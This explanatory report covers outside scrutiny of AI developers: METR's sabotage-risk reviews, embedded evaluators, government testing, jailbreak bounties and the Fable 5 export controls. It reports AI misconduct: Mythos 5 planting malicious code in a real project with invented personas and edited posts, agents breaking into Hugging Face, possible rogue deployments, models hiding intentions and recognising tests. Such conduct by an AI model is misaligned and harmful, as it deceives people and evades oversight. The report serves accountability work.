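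The list led to at least one correction. METR had asked whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A model that gets lower scores for admitting to bad intentions may learn to leave them out, which makes its reasoning less useful for catching misbehaviour. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

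METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists three significant and nine minor issues, some of which were not in an earlier draft that listed six significant and 17 minor ones. METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main remaining worry was that Opus 4 might pursue bad aims "instinctually", without writing anything down that a monitor could catch.

The correction is strong evidence that METR influenced Anthropic, because METR asked a precise question and Anthropic had already given a different answer. Anthropic also reviewed METR's account before publication and did not change it.

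METR's next review, of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, took a month. METR sent comments on 25 February 2026, Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March, and METR then dropped two significant and six minor issues. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had traced the danger mainly to reinforcement learning, although a model could also pick up bad aims at other stages of training.

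In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, METR said its confidence rested partly on the public having used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence a company doesn't have when it decides whether to release a model. METR also thought that Opus 4.6 might recognise Anthropic's test scenarios as tests, in which case its good behaviour would prove little.

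These counts of resolved issues measure changes to a document. METR also recommended changes to Anthropic's practices, such as monitoring close to 100% of Claude Code use instead of 10%. That would take much more work than rewriting a paragraph, and the counts do not show whether Anthropic did it.

### The survey of 16 employees

METR's harshest criticism was of how Anthropic had ruled out that Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether, with modest improvements to the software around it, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five to clarify their answers. In its February 2026 Risk Report, the company said that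 none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults with this:

- The lowest probability that employees could choose was "<50%", so even a unanimous result would have been compatible with a risk of nearly one in two.
- The survey told employees that Anthropic would use it to help rule the danger in or out, and the key table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".
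- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, which may have put pressure on them to change their minds.
- One of the five never directly answered the question, so it was inaccurate to say that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold.

METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research dangerously without fully automating it. If models ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction, progress could still accelerate enormously.

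In its summary, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating a key field of research since its release. METR's disagreement with Anthropic's method still matters because Anthropic might use the method again on a model that can automate research.

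METR published two versions of this review, one of them written on the assumption that Anthropic would make two small corrections, disclosing that one employee had never answered directly and adding the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. The survey itself had more serious faults, which Anthropic could fix only by running a better one. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option such as "<1%". It had already criticised the same survey in March, but Anthropic had not resolved that complaint, and its response was at most a partial change.

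Anthropic still had the right to veto either of the 2026 reviews. It never did, though METR rephrased one point in March to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR said both times that it wanted to limit Anthropic's control to redactions, and Anthropic agreed to this in October.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR also persuaded Anthropic's competitors to give it some internal access. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, it assessed the danger from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that each company provided its most capable internal model or models, with their unedited chains of thought. The companies also shared unpublished information, such as how they used the models.

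In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. A minimal rogue deployment is far from a catastrophe, so the finding is compatible with METR's reviews of Anthropic, though less comforting. Two months after METR published the report, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

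METR said that none of the information the companies redacted was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

METR was also gaining access to the companies' safeguards. One of its staff members spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, found several new weaknesses, and published the results in March. In October METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, which a METR employee had carried out with someone from the non-profit Redwood Research.

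### Coxon's resignation and the September pledges

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Coxon thought neither Anthropic nor its competitors were developing AI responsibly. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his equity would have vested, which made it hard to accuse him of exaggerating how powerful Anthropic's models were in order to raise the value of his own shares.

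Within four days, Amodei published his first essay on pacing AI development. In it, he promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trained its models and the finished models themselves. Amodei asked every frontier developer to do the same, and Altman made a matching pledge for OpenAI on 12 September.

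Much of the groundwork was done before Coxon resigned. METR had been reading Anthropic's unredacted reports since August 2025, and in July 2026 it published an article on the access that outsiders would need to investigate an incident. On 29 September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) said that Apollo had spent the last couple of months preparing to become an embedded evaluator. Apollo therefore probably started preparing before the resignation.

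Anthropic's first formal partner was the consulting firm Accenture, not either of these groups. Anthropic announced the partnership on 18 September, and each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years (Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026)). Large companies rarely agree on such sums in ten days, so the two companies had probably begun talking before the resignation.

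Coxon's resignation most likely affected the timing of Anthropic's promise of employee-like access more than its content. However, the evidence doesn't prove that Anthropic had already decided to offer this access, and no dated plan is public.

The Hugging Face intrusion gave both companies another reason. Apollo argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught it, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo was about to do this kind of work, so it had an interest in saying so, but its argument is sound because the intrusion happened during an internal test. OpenAI was also responding to its competitor Anthropic, which had made much the same pledge just before.

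### The White House Accord

On 29 September, the companies made a similar pledge to the US government in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that several AI companies signed with President Trump. The commitments include working with independent outside auditors or evaluators. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?*.

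On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The September pledges came more than two weeks before the Accord, so the Accord can't explain them unless the companies already knew what the government would ask for. It may explain why the companies kept them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites both Amodei's promise and the Accord as background to its October announcement. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI presented its November programme as a way of meeting the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

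The Accord sets an easier standard, because a company can work with an outside auditor without giving it anything close to an employee's access. OpenAI measured its programme against that standard when it cited the Accord. The December deadline came after Anthropic and OpenAI had announced their arrangements, so the deadline is more likely to affect Google, Meta and the other signatories.

### What the evaluators can see and publish

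Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. The six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. It could still require them to redact some sensitive information.

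OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire works on understanding the models' internal processes. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication. Apollo and Transluce have each described their terms in some detail.

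| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, with "ongoing" access promised | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools, similar to an employee's access | Models in training, testing and internal use, within an agreed scope | A handful of models, including at least one unreleased, and selected tests and records |
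| Publication | Anthropic can redact but not veto | Public reports, including on the limits of its access | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and results on unreleased models stay private |

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

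The ban on publishing results about unreleased models is a serious limit, since an unreleased model took part in the Hugging Face intrusion. If Transluce found a similar danger in a model OpenAI was using only internally, the public would not learn of it from Transluce's report. However, the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can hold back a model, will get the unredacted report. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee.

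Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. Von Arx said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. At OpenAI, Apollo can speak freely only to people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches it, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). This rule could deter the employees an evaluator most needs to hear from, those who want to report a problem without their managers knowing.

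OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the groups were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also describes plans to examine whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether models do so while OpenAI's staff are using them, and whether anyone would notice from the models' reasoning. An evaluator who receives only a finished model cannot study most of this.

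Even so, OpenAI has delivered only part of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz thought the assessors were credible and the programme was valuable, but he considered the programme a retreat from the pledge. It may still grow, as Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details.

### Anthropic's redactions

On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Under Anthropic's terms, METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to the assessment.

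Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, because details of how one company speeds up its research could help others do the same. Any company would also want to keep such details from its competitors. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed, and the agreement let Anthropic redact anything that was not already public, whatever its reason.

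The redactions in 2025 were small, and METR judged that publishing the missing details would add little or nothing to safety or transparency. A year later, METR could see far more, but the public could check much less of its reasoning. Readers got a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, so they knew roughly what was missing. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, which makes the conclusions harder to accept on trust.

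The assessment still raised concerns about how close the leading companies were to building AI that improves itself, and prompted new calls for regulation, according to NPR. Less than four weeks later, Anthropic announced its November pause.

### Who pays, who chooses and who can say no

Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. Its arrangement with Accenture is hard to reconcile with this. Accenture helps other businesses adopt AI, and it is now investing alongside Anthropic, whose models it will assess. A harsh report could harm Accenture's business. Anthropic acknowledges there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

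Transluce avoids part of the problem by accepting no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and workspace. METR has some protection because it secured funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Few other evaluators could raise that much, and if many more companies need auditors, someone with an interest in the result will have to pay most of them. Critics of Anthropic's leaked bill had raised a similar worry.

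Both companies also chose their own evaluators. OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce employees, which lets it screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Such checks are reasonable, and the companies have so far chosen groups with a record of criticising them. But a company can replace an evaluator it dislikes. Transluce has an incentive to stay on good terms with OpenAI during its six weeks inside the company, because the larger assessment planned for 2027 depends on OpenAI's cooperation.

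Gyges went further and argued in September that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it lacked independence, staff and authority. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thought METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it were held to the rules for accountants.

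METR's record eases some doubts about its independence. In May, METR judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate in a published review that Anthropic could have vetoed. That is stronger evidence of independence than METR's agreement with Anthropic's conclusions in all three of its reviews from October 2025 to May 2026, which could reflect either social ties or a risk that really was low. The $71 million should let METR hire, but money cannot quickly increase the number of people who know how to test frontier models. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, which is in early talks to evaluate Anthropic, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

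Gyges's objection about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors represent a regulator, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Sending METR away would embarrass Anthropic after such public promises, and with the White House expecting companies to have auditors. But no law would stop Anthropic from doing so, and METR cannot order the company to act on its findings.

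## Reports of specific flaws from government testers, bounty hunters and researchers

Companies fix specific security flaws faster and more reliably than they respond to most other criticism. In 2025, OpenAI repaired two flaws in one of its products within a business day after US government testers reported them. But OpenAI never wanted these flaws, just as it never wanted its GPT-4o update to flatter users, so the quick repair is weak evidence that it is open to criticism. Developers have found it harder to correct a model's behaviour, and they have been slower to give independent researchers the protection they asked for.

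### What government testers found in 2025

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is the American counterpart of the UK AI Security Institute. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to new models before and after release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). Both companies also work with the UK institute, and on 12 September 2025 each published an account of what the two institutes had found.

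| Tester and target | Number of findings | Repairs |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent | Two | Both within one business day |
| UK institute, on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse | More than a dozen reports | Several kinds of fix, with no times given |
| Both institutes, on Anthropic's misuse classifiers | No count, but five examples | Patches, better filters and one redesign, with no times given |

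ChatGPT Agent can operate a computer for its user. The two flaws could have let a skilled attacker take control of the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. It then found a method of bypassing them that worked about half the time.

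The British institute began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025. The two teams met about weekly. After each round of attacks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the institute attacked them again. Some reports led OpenAI to change the product, and others led it to change how it enforced its rules or trained its classifiers. OpenAI does not claim to have fixed everything the institute reported.

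Anthropic made its most substantial repair after the discovery of a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. The company says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness. It could have blocked only that one technique, so the redesign is good evidence that it took the report seriously.

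Nearly all of these details come from the companies. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, confirmed that the work had led to "concrete security improvements", and UK AISI welcomed the two accounts, but both referred readers to the companies for specifics. The companies chose the examples and would have had good reason to leave out any unfixed flaw. Still, they credit the testers for the repairs, so these count as acknowledged changes.

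The testers also had unusually good conditions. OpenAI let the British institute read its monitoring system's reasoning and switched off the account bans that would have stopped a real attacker. Because the testers reported privately, the companies could fix the flaws without first defending themselves in public. No fix required a company to admit that one of its policies was wrong.

### What bug bounties pay for

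Bug bounties open this kind of testing to more people. OpenAI launched one in 2023 that paid between $200 and $20,000 for ordinary security flaws, and it raised the maximum to $100,000 in March 2025. The original programme excluded jailbreaks and harmful answers, which OpenAI argued were not separate bugs it could fix directly.

Companies later set up separate bounties for jailbreaks. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak that got ChatGPT Agent to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions. Entrants had to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many succeeded.

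Anthropic has published more results. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of an early version of its classifiers. The 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying and didn't find one, but that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a more usable version to the public for a week. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. That May it offered a new bounty of up to $25,000.

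Anthropic sees bounties and government testing as complementary because bounties bring in many varied reports, while expert teams can find subtle attacks that take deep technical knowledge. But in both cases the company decides what counts as a flaw. A bounty rewards people for testing safeguards that the company already wants to work. No frontier developer is known to offer one for reports that it broke its own safety framework, such as the Midas Project's report of an apparent breach by OpenAI.

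### The flaw that led to export controls

In June 2026 a single flaw report led to Anthropic's two best models going offline for almost three weeks. Soon after Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, researchers at Amazon, one of its largest investors, found a way to prompt the model into identifying software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

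The government heard about the finding on 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

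On 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the models. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take them down and received no details of the threat. Anthropic did not comply. That evening the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

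The flaw was probably minor. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the vulnerabilities in the demonstration as simple and already known. The company later found that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask. Other security leaders signed an open letter against the controls and also pointed out that rival models had the same capability (Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026)).

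An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. This helps explain the alarm over Amazon's finding, though it does not make the finding more serious. Fable 5 differed from Mythos 5 only in its safeguards, so officials may have worried that a small gap in those safeguards would lead to a larger one.

Amazon's report triggered the controls but probably wasn't enough on its own, as officials also had other grievances. The National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, and the government had objected to one of the foreign companies with access to Mythos. Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the Pentagon over military use of its models. The Decoder cites a source who thought Anthropic's wider relationship with the government might have mattered more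 than the security risk.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", which would mean the model was already well protected when the government took it off the market.

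### Private disclosure compared with going to the government

Private disclosure might have produced the same classifier without cutting off hundreds of millions of users. In ordinary software security, researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Anthropic had known about Amazon's finding for three days at most when it got its 90-minute deadline, which is too little time to conclude that private disclosure had failed.

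It is uncertain what Anthropic would have done with more time. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the report as isolated, and that the controls would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. Anthropic may have been right that the flaw was harmless, but believing so may still have made it less likely to fix the flaw quickly.

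The government obtained commitments from Anthropic that went well beyond the flaw. Anthropic promised officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, set aside computing power for government research, and monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Some of this extended work already under way, but the scale and timing suggest that the controls had a large influence. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the risk of another shutdown could also have hindered the company's share listing.

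That leverage has drawbacks. The government used it on a flaw that outside experts considered trivial, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". Moussouris points to a precedent from 2013, when countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement, added rules on "intrusion software" that were so broad they accidentally covered people who report and repair flaws. She helped negotiate exemptions for these people over several years (Luta Security). Researchers may also hesitate to report a minor flaw if they could lose a tool they rely on as a result. Some Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched", while others regretted never getting to use Fable 5.

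*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

### Mythos 5 attacks a real software project

A few weeks later, government testers found a problem that a new classifier could not fix. The UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking ability of several models by having them search for a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It had given them internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems.

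They found that Claude Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The model had invented several people and used their accounts to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also left messages offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same task, and some later agents used the invented people's accounts. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

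UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run.

The institute accepted part of the blame. Nobody had monitored the tests as they ran or told the models to leave outsiders alone. Mistakes in some of the instructions also led Mythos 5 to believe it could not solve the task within its limits. But it behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed.

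The companies' first responses focused on testing practices. Anthropic called for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents", as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). OpenAI promised clearer procedures for reporting incidents and planned to bring together evaluators, government institutes and other developers. Better procedures would help contain such a model but wouldn't explain why it was willing to deceive strangers.

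In October, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) the same day. It had recreated the situation in a simulation and found that Mythos 5 attacked just as often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation. But its justifications were invalid, and it frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even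 when a model appears to think nothing is real.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's simulations, but they also mentioned more often that they were being tested. Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Either could be right. METR had raised the same doubt about Opus 4.6. This doubt makes better behaviour harder to confirm than a software repair, which a tester can check by repeating the attack.

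Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's changes that summer, including the training pause and staff transfers, to both the institute's findings and three other incidents, in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems. The changes are at best a partial fix, because nobody has shown that the underlying behaviour is gone.

### Safe harbours for independent researchers

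Government testers work with a company's permission, but independent researchers often lack it, because testing a model's safeguards can mean trying to get harmful answers from it that the company's terms of service forbid. The company can respond by closing the researcher's account, and some researchers also fear being sued.

In March 2024 hundreds of researchers and other experts signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test models in good faith. A year later, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, repeated the request for legal protection and proposed a system for handling flaw reports, modelled on the way they are handled in software security.

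| Demand | Source | What companies have done |
|---|---|---|
| Legal protection for good-faith research on safety as well as security | Letter and paper | OpenAI and Anthropic protect security research that follows their rules; coverage of safety research is less clear |
| Independent reviewers to help decide who gets research access, so that companies cannot pick friendly evaluators or ban critical ones | Letter | Companies still choose |
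| Standard flaw reports, with rules for researchers to follow | Paper | Anthropic and partners have started drafting a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks |
| Disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw | Paper | Separate programmes for particular risks, such as Anthropic's for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 |
| A shared system for passing reports to every company affected | Paper | Anthropic has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks; no industry-wide system is known |

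The letter's organisers reported that OpenAI had extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of their proposal, although they found the scope ambiguous. The wider demand was still unmet in January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues called on developers and policymakers to introduce safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing. They wanted the protection to depend on following established good practice, so that it would not excuse careless work.

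Anthropic handles reports from outside researchers under its Responsible Disclosure Policy. A separate policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, covers flaws that Claude finds in other people's software. Anthropic now both receives and makes such reports, so it has its own interest in clear rules for people who report flaws.

The Amazon case strengthens the argument for sharing reports. Longpre and colleagues had warned that many flaws affect several companies' models at once. Amazon's researchers reported a problem with Fable 5. Other companies' models could produce the same results, some of them without a jailbreak, but the government restricted only Anthropic's models.

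The severity scale that Anthropic later proposed with Amazon, Microsoft and Google might have helped officials judge Anthropic's claim that the flaw was minor. It would score a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do that existing tools don't, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. However, the scale's credibility will depend on who applies it, because the companies drafting it would benefit from low scores for flaws in their own products.

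Researchers without a safe harbour have to choose between access and independence. If they sign a contract with OpenAI, they can get early models and versions with fewer safeguards, but they need the company's approval to publish, as METR did for its gpt-oss review. Researchers without a contract can publish freely, but they usually have access only to the public model and may lose their accounts. Independent reviewers could have eased this choice by granting access without the company's control, but no frontier developer is known to have accepted them.

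## Research papers that criticise safety tests

Some researchers argue that a company's tests do not support its conclusion that a model is safe. This is harder for the company to address than a reported jailbreak, which it can patch. Since 2024 developers have published more of what these critics wanted, such as human experts' scores on the same tests, but they still rarely say which results would have changed their conclusions. Researchers, including some at the developers themselves, have also argued that penalising what a model writes in its reasoning teaches it to hide its aims. Developers accepted this criticism more readily.

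### OpenAI's biology tests in 2024

When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it rated the risk that the model would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as "medium", meaning it could help people who were already experts. A "high" rating would have meant that the model could help someone with only basic training, and OpenAI would have had to add safeguards before releasing it. OpenAI argued that the model could not replace the hands-on laboratory skills that a novice lacks.

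OpenAI released a model before finishing a safety test it was developing in a real laboratory, and relied on multiple-choice tests instead. Righetti (2024), in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, pointed out that a multiple-choice test can rule out a danger only if it is clearly easier than the real task and the model clearly fails it. None of OpenAI's three tests met both conditions.

| Test | o1-preview | Human experts | Why it doesn't rule out the danger |
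|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, on correcting laboratory procedures | 81% | About 79%, with internet access | The model did as well as the experts |
| A test of practical knowledge that published papers leave out | 69.1%, for a near-final version | OpenAI gave no figure | Readers can't tell whether 69% is a good score |
| Cloning Scenarios, on planning how to copy and combine DNA | 39.4%, for a near-final version | About 60%, with specialist software | The test is hard, and some weapons don't require this skill |

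ProtocolQA's creators had already published the expert score for the test, but OpenAI did not mention it. Testing the model alone could also miss what a person and a model can do together. In an earlier OpenAI test, novices scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o's help, although GPT-4o alone later scored about zero on what seems to have been the same test.

Righetti claimed only that the published results could not show whether o1-preview was dangerous. He worked for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had funded two of the three tests. He praised OpenAI for publishing enough to make the criticism possible, since other companies published much less.

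### Stein-Perlman's review

In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), Zach Stein-Perlman found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all failed to show how their test results supported their safety conclusions. By then OpenAI was comparing its o3 model with human experts, and o3 matched or beat them on most of the biology tests, but OpenAI still rated it below High. The company said its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices but did not explain why it believed they couldn't do so yet. Google reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro but gave no human scores for comparison. Anthropic listed thresholds for many tests but did not say what most of them meant or which ones decided the rating.

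Stein-Perlman also thought the companies made too little effort to draw out their models' abilities. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with a better set-up, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google's model scored about 0.15 on a test of AI research, but 0.72 when Google allowed it several attempts. On another set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for a version of Claude that had scored 0.51 in METR's tests, although Anthropic said the two figures were not directly comparable. Stein-Perlman admitted to cherry-picking these examples, because the companies published too little for a systematic comparison.

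He thought companies could easily explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, but he conceded that better testing would cost more.

### A checklist for safety reports

Righetti and others then turned the complaints into a reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which lists 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. One criterion is whether the company says which results would rule a danger in or out. The group consulted 23 experts, including some at frontier AI companies.

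Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* For 16 of the 23 criteria they compared, at least one report gave some or all of the required information. No report met the other seven, which included giving full details of how the company drew out the model's abilities and stating what evidence would have overturned its conclusion.

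The details missing from the developers' reports could change how a reader saw a model. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Google's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress, but it had used an easier format. In the format that the test's creators recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

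### What the companies changed

OpenAI dealt with the missing human scores first, and by April 2025 it was publishing expert baselines. By then it had also replaced ProtocolQA's multiple-choice questions with written answers to make the test "harder and more realistic". Both changes closely match Righetti's complaints, so he may well have influenced them, but OpenAI did not credit him.

Comparisons with experts' scores soon became less reassuring. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, models now clearly outscore experts on most public multiple-choice biology tests. A company that publishes a result like this shows that the test can no longer rule out danger.

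Anthropic and OpenAI responded by treating some models as dangerous without proof that they were. Anthropic called its stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 "a precautionary decision", prompted by the model's better test results. OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it would not "wait and see" whether an attack happened before choosing its safeguards. By February 2026, it had rated some models High for biology and used the same reasoning to rate GPT-5.3-Codex High for hacking.

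Anthropic's decision is what Righetti's argument implies a company should do when its tests are inconclusive. But the rising scores explain the decision better than the criticism does, and Anthropic made it a month before Stein-Perlman's review. The decision also resolves the question for only one level of danger. The company then has to show that the model falls short of the next level, and the same criticisms apply to the tests it uses to show this.

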